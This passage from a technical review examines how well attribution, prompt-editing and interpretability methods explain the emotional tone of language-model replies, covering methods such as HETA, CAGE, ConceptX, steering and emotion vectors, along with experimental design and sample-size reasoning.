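For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.36 but leaves their order unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results. With this control, random scores preserved the output least well for both main models on both sets of film reviews.

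The companion test removes high-scored tokens and measures how much the output changes. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, random scores beat all seven established methods on both models, even with the control in place. One possible reason is that the test counts any change in the model's predictions, including changes caused by garbled text. Another is that a review can still be clearly negative without its most negative phrase. The result supports the advice in *ICE* to include a random baseline.

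### How the metric changes the ranking

Two similar-sounding tests can give opposite results for the same method. Huang and Chan also deleted tokens from IMDb reviews in order of importance and recorded how often Llama changed its label. Integrated Gradients did slightly worse than a random order, scoring 0.169 against 0.177, where higher is better. When they started with no tokens and added the most important first, Integrated Gradients clearly beat random order, scoring 0.128 against 0.172, where lower is better. The tokens it ranked highest were enough to support a label, but deleting them did not reliably change it.

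Results also depend on whether the model is allowed to redirect its attention after a removal. Huang and Chan's method had the best average in the controlled removal test on both models. When they froze attention at its original values, their method scored below plain attention on one of the models.

Two studies conflict in a similar way over ReAGent, a method that replaces words with natural alternatives. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, describe it as consistently second to their own method. In Huang and Chan's controlled test of preserving the output, it had the lowest average of any method except random scores. Huang and Chan ran a version that needs less computation, and the two studies used different models and mostly different datasets, so both rankings could be correct for their own conditions.

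HETA multiplies two measures of a token's influence by a third:

$$a_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ measures how much attention flows from token $i$ to the target, accounting for the size of the value vectors. $S_i$ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes, which can reveal an influence where the gradient is near zero. $I_i$ is the change in the model's predictions when the token is masked, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights.

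HETA scored 10.3 for removal on a test of long-range word associations with the model GPT-J, and the next best method scored 2.05. Part of this lead could be unrelated to accuracy, because Huang and Chan showed that the number of retained words affects the score in this kind of test. None of the study's main datasets concerns sentiment.

Pramanik and colleagues also built 2,000 texts in which the evidence is meant to be known. Each joins part of a story to a passage from a science quiz, followed by a question such as where photosynthesis mainly takes place. The score is the share of attribution on the evidence in the science passage minus the share on the story. HETA's scores are never negative and, according to the paper, add up to 1, so the result cannot exceed 1, yet the paper reports 4.80 for GPT-J. The numbers must come from some other calculation, so readers can't interpret their size.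 A model may also know from training that photosynthesis happens in leaves, so the passage need not have caused the answer, a problem that using an invented password avoids.

An intervention provides better support for HETA. The researchers replaced the internal contributions of highly ranked tokens with those from a reference run and measured how much the correct word's log probability changed. On GPT-J, HETA's ranking correlated with these changes at 0.78, compared with 0.49 for a method based on attention alone.

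### When methods disagree

Methods that have each passed some test may still disagree with one another. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared how several methods ranked the words of film reviews, using a small transformer called DistilBERT. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

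The tau between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method, was 0.14 on IMDb and 0.05 on SST-2. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.05 means the methods put only about 52 or 53 of every 100 pairs of words in the same order. Integrated Gradients agreed much better with Grad-SHAP, with taus of 0.55 and 0.50, but Grad-SHAP is based on Integrated Gradients, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct.

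Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by how well it agrees with other methods, since no method has been established as the standard. That seems right, particularly because different formulas measure different things. Neely and colleagues also suggest having people check whether explanations fit human intuition for the task, but this would favour plausible maps over faithful ones.

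### Following influence through the reply

Most of these tests check explanations of a single word. In a longer reply, the prompt can also act indirectly, by shaping an early sentence that then shapes a later one. Nguyen's Attribution Contract requires researchers to state whether the text the model has already generated can receive attribution scores. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) present a method that assigns scores to this text and then passes them back to the prompt.

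Their framework, CAGE, applies an ordinary attribution method to each generated sentence, scoring both the prompt and the earlier sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose that the first sentence of the reply to the dog's owner depends 0.7 on the sad news and 0.3 on "Be warm". The second depends 0.1 on the news, 0.1 on the instruction and 0.8 on the first sentence. The total influence of the news on the second sentence is then

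$$0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.66$$

and that of the instruction is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34. A method that ignored the first sentence would rate the two as equal.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received roughly their fair share of the attribution. CAGE raised this proportion in 17 of 20 combinations of method and model. For a method that removes one sentence at a time, it rose from 0.19 to 0.44 on Qwen 3 4B. In deletion tests on the same problems, CAGE improved the results in all 40 comparisons, by 16 percent on average. Those tests replaced sentences with end-of-text markers, another unnatural input, but they did so for each method both with and without CAGE.

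CAGE seems well suited to tone because much of a reply's warmth may depend on how it begins. But it sets negative scores to zero, so it ignores anything that makes a reply less warm, such as an instruction to be brief. The rescaling also assigns all the influence to the prompt, even if the warmth came from training.

### A checkable test for tone

A method that gives most of its score to irrelevant text in the password test is a poor choice for finding the source of warmth in a long conversation. Passing the test is less informative than failing it, because passing shows only that a method can find one decisive cue for one word, while a warm reply can take many forms and may have several sufficient cues. The film review test is somewhat closer to the problem of tone because the evidence is emotional and spread out, but a review's label describes the model's input, not the tone of its output.

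Researchers could plant a cause of tone much as Zhang and colleagues planted a password. They could train a model to reply warmly whenever a message mentions the colour teal and briskly otherwise, then confirm the rule by sampling many replies to messages with and without the word. Given the message "My dog died this morning. What do I do with his teal bed?", a faithful map of the reply's warmth should highlight "teal". A method that highlighted "died" would fail, however convincing its map looked. Researchers would still have to vary the sad news separately, because training might not have removed the model's usual response to a death.

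## Experiments that edit the prompt and measure the tone

Planting a cause of tone, as in the "teal" example, requires training a model for the purpose. An easier method is to edit an existing chatbot's prompt, have it reply again and rate the tone of the new reply. Few published experiments do all of this. Some rate the edited prompt instead of the reply, and others rate the reply's accuracy but not its tone.

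### ConceptX

Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, describe ConceptX, a method that scores the words of a prompt by how much they move the whole reply towards a chosen target. For the message about the dog's bed, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Pick out the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) that have many links in ConceptNet, a database of how words relate to one another. Here they might be "dog", "died", "morning" and "bed".
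2. Have GPT-4o mini suggest a neutral replacement for each, such as "rested" for "died". Other versions of ConceptX delete the word or use its antonym.
3. Write many versions of the message, each with a different combination of original and replaced words, and have the model reply to all of them.
4. Convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar it is to the embedding of the target. The target can be the original reply, a reference text, or a word for some quality, such as "sad".
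5. Compare the replies to versions that kept a word with the replies to versions that replaced it.

If $v(S)$ is the similarity to the target when the message keeps only the content words in the set $S$, the score of a word $c$ is

$$\phi(c) = \text{mean of } v(S) \text{ with } c \;-\; \text{mean of } v(S) \text{ without } c$$

So if replies have an average similarity to "sad" of 0.45 with "died" in the message and 0.20 without it, "died" scores 0.25.

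ConceptX suits tone better than most attribution methods because it compares embeddings of whole replies, so it can give two differently worded condolences similar values. But an embedding captures a text's topic as well as its tone. For example, "Grief is a common response to the death of a pet" is close in meaning to sadness, but it would be a cold reply to someone whose dog had just died.

The neutral replacements don't always leave a sensible sentence either. In one of the paper's examples, making all five replacements turns "a depressed fifteen-year-old's suicidal poetry" into "a neutral fifteen-thing-object's creative writing".

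ConceptX is designed to ignore function words such as "not", "my" and "his", so it could not find that the model was warm because the user wrote "his bed" instead of "the bed". In "I'm not angry, just tired", it could score "angry" but not the word that negates it. Amara and colleagues acknowledge the problem with negation.

### The ConceptX sentiment experiment

The abstract of the ConceptX paper reports a sentiment shift of 0.252, against 0.131 for random edits. To get these figures, the researchers asked two models, Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, whether short sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. They used each attribution method to pick the word that mattered most to the model's answer. They then removed that word and used a separate RoBERTa-based classifier to measure how much the probability of the sentence's sentiment changed.

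| How the word was chosen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.132 | 0.133 |
| ConceptX, aimed at a sentiment | 0.193 | 0.227 |
| ConceptX, neutral replacements | 0.252 | 0.253 |
| ConceptX, deletions | 0.281 | 0.247 |
| ConceptX, antonyms | 0.297 | 0.232 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.417 | 0.417 |

Replacing the chosen word with an antonym instead of removing it produced larger shifts for every method, including random choice.

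The experiment doesn't measure the tone of generated replies, because the classifier rated the edited review sentence, which a person had written. It is also a poor test of whether ConceptX explains Gemma or Mistral. GPT-4o mini scored highest by a wide margin, though it was given only the sentence and its sentiment label and told to name the word most responsible. Its score was the same for both models, presumably because it chose much the same words each time. A method can therefore do well on this test by picking words that sound emotional, whether or not Gemma or Mistral relied on them.

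Amara and colleagues came closer to testing generated tone when they added "You are a woman" or "You are a man" to neutral requests, such as describing an ideal CEO. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of the 240 prompts, while TokenSHAP did so in fewer than a tenth. This is encouraging because the researchers knew which word they had added, and ConceptX had to work from the replies. However, a high rank would be wrong if the model gave a woman and a man the same advice, and the researchers note that replies were not always strongly biased.

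### MExGen and models' own explanations

If GPT-4o mini can choose emotional words so well, a chatbot might also be able to explain why it sounded warm. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* compares such self-explanations with its own method, MExGen, on news summaries. MExGen first drops whole sentences from the input and measures how much the output changes. It then repeats the process on phrases or words within the most important sentences, which avoids thousands of runs on a long article.

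MExGen measures change by the log probability of the original output when the model's probabilities are available. Otherwise, it compares the new text with the original, using measures such as embedding similarity, the probability that another language model would produce the original from the new text, and whether the new text follows logically from the original.

The last option would be a poor measure of tone. Suppose the chatbot first wrote "I'm so sorry about your dog. You could donate the bed", and after an edit to the prompt wrote only "You could donate the bed." The second reply follows from the first, so the score would barely reflect the loss of the condolence. In principle, a researcher could replace any of these measures with a warmth rating.

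To compare MExGen with self-explanations, the researchers asked each model to rank the parts of an article by their importance to its summary. They then removed the highest-ranked parts, up to 20 percent of the text, and measured how much the output changed. Higher scores are better. One version of MExGen scored 18.9 on a set of BBC-style one-sentence summaries, measured by log probability, while the small model Granite-3.3's own ranking scored 9.5. The ranking from the much larger DeepSeek-V3 came closer to MExGen, scoring 13.5 on longer news summaries with a measure based only on text. The simplest version of MExGen also scored 13.5 there, and the best version scored 14.1.

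This is the opposite of the result for GPT-4o mini, probably because the tests differ. Naming the saddest word in a sentence takes only a good sense of language, whereas these models had to identify what had affected their own output. A chatbot that cites "died" to explain its warmth may just be picking the word any reader would pick.

MExGen usually leaves system prompts out of the scoring because they are seldom relevant to a summary. A user who kept that default would not find out that the instruction "Be warm and brief" had produced the condolence.

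### The smallest edit that changes a reply

Instead of scoring every word, one can search for the smallest edit that would have led to a different output. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) introduced a version of this for classifiers, as an answer to questions of the form "Why p and not q?" Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, extended the idea to generated text. If $x_0$ is the original prompt and $y_0$ the original reply, they look for a new prompt $x$ that solves

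$$\text{minimise } d(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x_0, y_0, y) \ge \delta$$

$d$ counts the edits, $y$ is the reply to $x$, and $g$ measures the difference the user cares about. The simpler of the two algorithms masks each part of the prompt in turn, has another model fill the gap, and collects a reply to each version. If no reply differs enough, it keeps the most successful edit and tries adding another.

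In one example from Luss and colleagues, someone asks Llama 3.1 about the worst part of its job. The model gives an informative answer only when asked about the most important part instead. Luss and colleagues tested measures of contradiction, preference and difference in wording. None of these is a tone score, but the drop in a warmth rating would fit into the same formula.

Such a search would produce an explanation that anyone could understand, for example "If you had written 'the bed', the reply would have been businesslike." But it could also find an edit that worked by luck. If a search tries 40 edits that don't affect the tone, and each has a 5 percent chance of drawing an unusually cold reply, the chance that at least one seems to work is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or about 87 percent. Anyone using this method for tone should test the winning edit again on fresh replies.

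### Steering with the words "positive" and "negative"

In their sentiment experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct 5,000 neutral prompts from a collection of web pages. They used attribution methods, including their own attention bias optimisation, to find the one token in each prompt that most favoured positive words over negative ones. They replaced that token with the word "negative" and used a classifier to rate what the model wrote next. They also ran the reverse test, replacing the token that most favoured negative words with "positive".

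| How the token was chosen | Negative outputs after "negative" | Positive outputs after "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| AT2 | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| TDD | 75.4% | 59.9% |
| TokenSHAP | 80.2% | 68.3% |
| Attention bias optimisation | 89.7% | 81.5% |

Replacing one word in the prompt clearly changed the sentiment of the output, but the new word may have caused the shift. Suppose a prompt begins "The council has released its annual report." Replacing "annual" with "negative" would probably make the continuation gloomy, even though "annual" had no effect on the tone of the original continuation.

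Every method inserted the same word, but the share of negative outputs ranged from 69.3 to 89.7 percent, so the choice of position mattered. A good position might just be one where "negative" fits the grammar and describes the main subject. The published results don't include random positions, which would show how much of the rise came from the inserted word alone. If random positions had also produced 70 percent negative outputs, AT2 would have contributed nothing.

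The figures for unedited prompts add up to 100 percent, so the classifier evidently had no neutral category. Some continuations it counted as negative may have had little emotional tone.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with toxic language avoids the problem of the inserted word. They took 1,225 prompts known to provoke toxic output, found the tokens that most led the model to favour words on a list of toxic terms, and replaced those tokens with blanks. The average toxicity of the next 20 tokens fell from 0.53 to 0.24 with their method, to 0.28 with AT2 and to 0.41 with TokenSHAP. The blanks added no emotion, so this is better evidence that the removed words helped make the output hostile. However, the experiment did not compare these results with random deletions or with deleting every swear word.

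### Levers and causes

These experiments mostly find changes to a prompt that would alter the tone, which is enough for a developer who wants a warmer chatbot. Explaining a particular reply, such as a cold one to a bereaved customer, requires finding a cause, something in the original prompt without which the tone would have been different.

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) gave emotional messages to two small open models and had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, label the emotion of each reply. Without a system prompt, Qwen3-4B answered 56 percent of sad messages with a sad reply. With the system prompt "You are very emotional", it did so for 95 percent. The instruction strongly affects the tone, but it can't have caused the sad replies given without it.

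The instruction also made the tone of the replies depend less on the user's message. The share of the model's sad replies that went to sad messages fell from about half to 15 percent, because the model had started to sound sad in response to all sorts of messages. The second model, Llama 3.2 3B, showed nearly the same pattern.

In another example, from safety research, Amara and colleagues used ConceptX to find and delete the word most responsible for a harmful reply, which lowered the success rate of attacks on Mistral from 46.3 to 24.2 percent. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly lowered it slightly more, to 22.3 percent. This difference does not show that the missing reminder explains the harmful replies better than the words of the attack do.

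Testing one edit at a time can also miss causes. If two parts of the prompt are each enough to produce the tone, removing only one may leave the tone unchanged.

### How the user's tone affects the reply

Zhang and Zhong's results suggest that chatbots don't simply copy the user's emotion. Without a system prompt, Qwen3-4B answered 81 percent of joyful messages with joy but only 18 percent of angry messages with anger.

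The labels are questionable, though. Qwen3-32B labelled both the users' messages and the replies, and it had written or rewritten many of the messages. In the paper's example of a sad message, the user writes "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" The angry and joyful messages also differed in subject, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of tone.

Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, tried to keep the subject constant by writing 52 questions in a neutral, a positive and a negative version for GPT-4. The paper reports an "emotional rebound", in which negative prompts usually receive neutral or positive answers. The design can't support that conclusion, for several reasons:

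- The versions differ in what they claim as well as in tone. The positive one is "It's obvious that coffee improves concentration, isn't it?" and the negative one begins "It's dubious to say that".
- GPT-4 rated its own answers, and the instructions asked whether each answer took an affirmative or a negative position. An answer that AI can't replace teachers counts as negative, however kindly the model puts it.
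- Bardol collected only one answer per prompt, with random sampling switched on.
- The numbers conflict. The table of results implies 13 negative answers in total, while the text reports 21.

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) ran a much better designed experiment in *How Human is AI?*. They randomly assigned people to praise GPT-4o, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral while asking it to improve a public statement about an unsafe toy. Four raters who didn't know the condition scored the improvement from 1 to 5. The average was 2.84 in the neutral group, 3.70 with praise and 3.53 with anger, and both differences from neutral were significant. Blame averaged 3.32, which was not significantly different.

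These scores measure the quality of a public statement, not the warmth of a reply to the user. Participants also wrote their own messages, so those who praised the model and those who stayed neutral may have asked for different improvements. The analysis controlled for message length but not for what participants requested.

Other experiments leave the request unchanged and put a separate sentence in front of it. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) adds one emotional sentence of five to eight words. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) used polite openings and rude ones, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" They ran every question ten times on each of three models and compared the versions question by question. Rudeness significantly lowered accuracy only on some humanities tasks. The models had to answer with a single letter,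 so the experiment couldn't measure their tone, but the same design would work if they wrote full replies and someone rated the warmth of those replies.

### Control edits

Even a one-word edit changes the sentence's rhythm, how common its wording is and how the model splits it into tokens, as well as the meaning the researcher intended to change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call this a compound treatment. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.1 percent of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the first figure would look like evidence of gender bias.

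They recommend comparing every edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same number of tokens, because paraphrases that change more tokens have larger effects. On one question, whether a patient could manage at home, the share of answers that changed rose from 6 percent when paraphrases changed 5 percent of the tokens to 14 percent when they changed 60 percent.

Yang and colleagues then repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice from two Llama models. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant when the edits were compared with matched paraphrases. All five involved the smaller model and a style edit that added expressive language such as "really", "very" and exclamation marks. Emotional wording had an effect that paraphrasing couldn't account for, although the tests measured medical decisions rather than tone.

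Repeated sampling doesn't replace the paraphrase control. When the researchers drew ten answers per prompt, the edit's effect was larger than the model's random variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, the effect did not exceed that of a paraphrase, which suggests the model would have reacted about as much to almost any edit.

A paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which would make the test too strict, and the medical dataset had only 100 cases. A nonsignificant result therefore doesn't prove that an edit had no effect. But the method can detect real effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer 87 percent of the time.

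### A test for the dog owner's message

A sound test of why the chatbot consoled the dog's owner could use six versions of the prompt.

| Version | System prompt | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Be warm and brief. | My dog died this morning. What do I do with his bed? |
| News edit | Be warm and brief. | My dog overslept this morning. What do I do with his bed? |
| News control | Be warm and brief. | My dog died this morning. What should I do with his bed? |
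| Instruction edit | Be clear and brief. | My dog died this morning. What do I do with his bed? |
| Instruction control | Be warm and concise. | My dog died this morning. What do I do with his bed? |
| Both edits | Be clear and brief. | My dog overslept this morning. What do I do with his bed? |

Each single edit changes one word, and so does its control. The last version shows whether the news and the instruction can substitute for each other. Because "overslept" is slightly comic in itself, it would be wise to repeat the test with other verbs, such as "moulted" and "barked". Several control paraphrases are better than one because they show how much the warmth varies when nothing important has changed.

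The model should answer each version many times, in a new conversation each time and with the sampling settings real users get. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a general procedure for comparing replies before and after an edit, which gives the size of the change and a p-value. It compares embeddings, so it would also pick up changes unrelated to tone, such as a reply that mentions washing the bed. Warmth ratings would be a better measure here.

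Raters should see the replies in random order, without the prompts. Blinding can't be perfect, because a reply like "I'm so sorry about your dog" reveals what the prompt was about. It helps to ask raters only how warm each reply sounds. Having several people rate some of the same replies shows whether they agree. A classifier can rate the remaining replies if its scores match the human ratings.

The number of replies depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each version needs about

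$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

replies. Suppose 90 percent of replies are warm with the news control and 80 percent with the news edit. Then $n$ is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 196. Six versions would need almost 1,200 short replies. If the proportions were 70 and 10 percent, the formula would give only 7, although 20 or more would be safer because the approximation is poor for such small samples.

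Graded ratings usually require fewer replies than warm-or-cold labels because they also capture small drops in warmth. If warmth on a seven-point scale has a standard deviation of 1, detecting a drop of half a point takes about 63 replies per prompt version.

All of this would explain the model's response to only one message. To learn how it responds to bereavement in general, a researcher needs to test many messages, and extra replies to the same message are a poor substitute. Suppose the effect of the news varies between messages with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 1,000 replies per version, spread over 5 messages, the standard error of the average effect is about 7 points. Spreading the same number of replies over 50 messages reduces it to less than 3 points.

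The same design can test a saliency map. Suppose a user writes "I'm heartbroken. My dog died this morning and the house feels empty", and the map gives "died" a high score and "heartbroken" a low one. If the map is accurate, replacing "died" should reduce the reply's warmth more than replacing "heartbroken", and this pattern should hold across many such messages.

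## Tracing emotional information from the prompt to the reply

Editing a prompt can show that a word affected the tone of the reply, but not how. The word may be far from the reply, and each layer can move its emotional information to another token or combine it with other information. Researchers have traced this information by reading the residual stream at each token, then changing it and observing the output. They found that this information often ends up at words and punctuation marks with no emotional meaning of their own, which makes highlighted text harder to interpret.

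### A direction for sentiment

Much of this work builds on *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), in which Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues studied small models that only continue text. They began with film reviews from a single template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". A model usually continues this with a word like "great". If the adjective and verb are changed to "horrible" and "hated", it continues with a word like "terrible".

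The researchers recorded the residual stream at the adjective in many such reviews and looked for a direction that separated the positive ones from the negative ones. The simplest of their five methods subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{positive}} - \bar{h}_{\text{negative}}$$

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the positive adjectives averaged (3, 1) and the negative ones (−1, 1). The direction would be the difference between these averages, (4, 0), so only the first number would represent sentiment. A token with the vector (2, 5) would count as positive and one with (−2, 5) as negative.

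All five methods found similar directions in GPT-2 small, with cosine similarities from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. A word's value along the direction also changed with context. In 96 percent of 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the negated word's value along one version of the direction had a different sign in the tenth layer than in the first.

A direction that tracks sentiment might still play no part in the output. To check, Tigges and colleagues took vectors from positive and negative review phrases and swapped only their components along the direction. In the model Pythia-1.4B, this reversed the judgement 17 percent of the time when the direction was the simple difference of averages, 54 percent when it was trained specifically to change the output, and less than 1 percent when it was random.

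Sentiment along this direction therefore affects the output, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the method used to find the direction. Tigges and colleagues warn that the trained version may overfit. A straight line may also be too simple. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar method captured general patterns of sentiment, but that its assumption of linearity held only approximately.

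### Nine attention heads and the word "movie"

The obvious way for a model to complete the template would be to look back from the last word to "incredible" and "enjoyed". GPT-2 small does this, but it also takes an indirect route. By patching activations and inspecting attention, Tigges and colleagues identified nine heads that do most of the work, in three steps:

1. Some heads pick out the adjective and the verb.
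2. Some of them write the sentiment into the residual stream at the second "movie", in "This movie is".
3. Later heads read the adjective, the verb and that "movie", and write the result at the final position, where the model predicts the next word.

One of the later heads attends mainly to "movie" and uses a summary of the reviewer's opinion that earlier heads have stored there. Its attention map would highlight a word that is the same in every review, and most people would probably conclude, wrongly, that the head had found the topic.

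The account is incomplete even for this template. When the researchers patched the circuit at the adjective and verb along only the sentiment direction, the predicted sentiment flipped in 58 percent of cases, compared with 97 percent when they patched along all directions. They also did little analysis of the MLPs, which they suspect handle much of the negation.

### Sentiment stored at commas

A larger model, Pythia-2.8B, relied more on such summaries. Tigges and colleagues gave it short stories in which John hates parties, Mary loves them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The story ends with "John feels very", and the model has to assign a higher probability to "nervous" than to "excited". Several important heads attended mostly to the comma after "John hates parties".

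The researchers measured how much the comma mattered by swapping value vectors between this story and one where John loves parties. They froze the attention weights because the model could otherwise have shifted attention away from the altered comma. The table shows how much the gap between the two answers' logits changed.

| Value vectors swapped | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| The phrase and its comma | −75% |
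| The phrase without its comma | −38% |
| The comma alone | −37% |

The comma had about as much effect as all the words before it. Punctuation mattered more relative to the words as distance increased. In a version with full stops after the phrases, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases with no intervening text, and 1.15 times the effect after 22 tokens of irrelevant text about hats and bicycles. If chatbots behave similarly, punctuation could matter a great deal in a long message that opens with bad news, but results from four distances in one invented story are weak evidence for that.

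The researchers then turned to real film reviews. They used ones that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent, with chance at 50. Ablation means removing or neutralising part of a model to see what is lost. Here they ablated only the sentiment direction, which in its simplest form turns each vector $h$ into

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

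where $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length 1. Ablating it at every token lowered accuracy to 62 percent. That is a loss of 38 of the 50 points above chance, or 76 percent. Ablating it only at commas cost 18 points, or 36 percent, which is nearly half of the total loss. Ablating random directions at every token changed the results by less than 1 percent.

Accuracy may exaggerate the role of the commas, because a small change can tip a close decision. The gap between the logits for "positive" and "negative" fell by 71 percent when the researchers ablated the direction everywhere and by 18 percent when they ablated it at commas. By this measure, the commas account for about a quarter of the effect, which is still a large share for punctuation. Since tone is a matter of degree, the logit gap may be a better guide than accuracy. The models were also predicting a label, so the experiment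 doesn't measure how much a warm reply depends on the commas in a user's message.

### What a highlighted comma means

A comma can thus receive a high attention weight for a good reason, but the attention map will still be useless to a reader because, as with "angry" in "I'm not angry", the weight doesn't show which way the token pushes the output. If a head put 0.6 on the comma both when John hates parties and when he loves them, the two maps would be identical.

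The same deep colour could also mark an attention sink, a token that receives a large attention weight but contributes almost nothing. Tigges and colleagues partly dealt with this by multiplying attention weights by the lengths of the value vectors, which lowers the scores of such tokens. The adjusted score still doesn't show whether the comma carries information about love or hate.

Hiding punctuation would make the map tidier but less accurate. The model's answer would appear to come directly from "hates", when part of the information came through the comma.

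Methods that edit the input can trace sentiment to the word it came from, even when the model stores a summary of it at a later comma. Changing "hates" to "loves" changes both the word and whatever the model stores at the comma, so the measured effect includes both. Deleting the comma might have little effect, because the model could store the same summary at the next token. A saliency map that highlights "hates" and an attention map that highlights the comma can therefore both be right, since the first shows where the sentiment entered the text and the second shows where one head read it.

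### Extracting 171 emotion vectors

A warm reply involves more than positive sentiment, since condolences are warm and sad at once. Sofroniew and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, looked for separate directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, from "afraid" to "worthless". They extracted the vectors as follows:

1. They had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, about a character who feels it. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms.
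2. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. For each emotion, they averaged the results over its 1,200 stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.
4. They removed the main patterns of variation that also appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues.

Before the last step, the vector for emotion $e$ is

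$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar{h}_k$$

The subtraction means that each vector captures what distinguishes one emotion from the others. Whatever all 171 have in common cancels out.

The vectors seem to represent the emotions they are named after. On unrelated documents, each vector responded most strongly to passages that illustrated its emotion. The "sad" vector also directly raises the scores of output tokens such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely", which is one way it could affect the wording of a reply.

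### When the same words carry different emotions

Most emotional messages contain emotional words, so it is hard to know whether a vector responds to the words or to the situation. To separate the two, Sofroniew and colleagues used a message from a user who feels "really great" because Tylenol (paracetamol) has stopped their pain, and who wants more. They changed only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000.

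At the digit, early layers showed no clear difference between the two versions. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, and the difference was pronounced just before the reply. In a similar message about back pain, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose increased.

To explain an alarmed reply to the Tylenol message, a map would have to highlight the "8", which looks emotionally neutral. Highlighting "great" would not help, because the message's obvious emotional language is cheerful. Only the dose changed, so it must have caused the difference in activation. However, the test did not measure the tone of the replies.

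Another message shows how one sentence can change the emotional content of the next. A user writes that their ten-year marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party with close friends and live music. The description is identical in both versions, and activation of the "happy" vector across it was nearly the same in early layers. In late layers the activation differed, most strongly at "throwing" in "We're throwing a big anniversary party". The difference was very pronounced just before the reply.

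Attention to "throwing" in a late layer could therefore carry information about the state of the marriage. If the reply were gentle, a reader who saw "throwing" and "party" highlighted might find the tone puzzling, even though the head was in effect using information from "hard".

How the model represents a negated emotion also depends on the layer. When a user wrote that they were not feeling an emotion, that emotion's vector was still active at the emotion word in early layers but fell to nearly zero in late ones. In "I'm not angry, just tired", a highlight on "angry" in an attention map could reflect anger in an early layer and its absence in a late one. Many maps average attention over all layers, which mixes the two.

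### The colon before the reply

In these experiments, the word "Assistant" and a colon came before each reply. The colon is the last token the model reads before it writes, so the residual stream there determines the probabilities of the first word. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the emotion represented at the colon also predicts the reply that follows.

The researchers used the eight messages ending in "What do you think?", including the one from the person whose boss had fired them and the one about ancient honey. In each, the user's emotion differs from the one that would suit the reply. They generated 20 tokens of each reply and compared the emotion vectors' average activation over those tokens with their activation at two earlier tokens. The correlation was 0.87 for the colon and 0.59 for the punctuation at the end of the user's message. Squaring these correlations shows that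 activation at the colon accounts for about 76 percent of the variation in the reply's activation, and activation at the punctuation for about 35 percent.

The model therefore does more than carry the user's emotion over into its answer. For example, the "loving" vector rose between the end of the user's message and the colon in all eight conversations. A map restricted to the user's words would omit the colon, which is the most informative token.

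The result is limited evidence about tone because it covers only eight messages and the first 20 tokens of each reply. The reply's emotion was also measured with the emotion vectors rather than rated by people, so the correlation shows only that the vectors' readings at the colon predict their readings a little later. It also doesn't establish that later words depend on the colon, since the same emotion could come directly from the user's message.

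### Steering the reply

Steering provides causal evidence. It means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, and seeing how the output changes:

$$h' = h + s\,r\,\hat{v}_e$$

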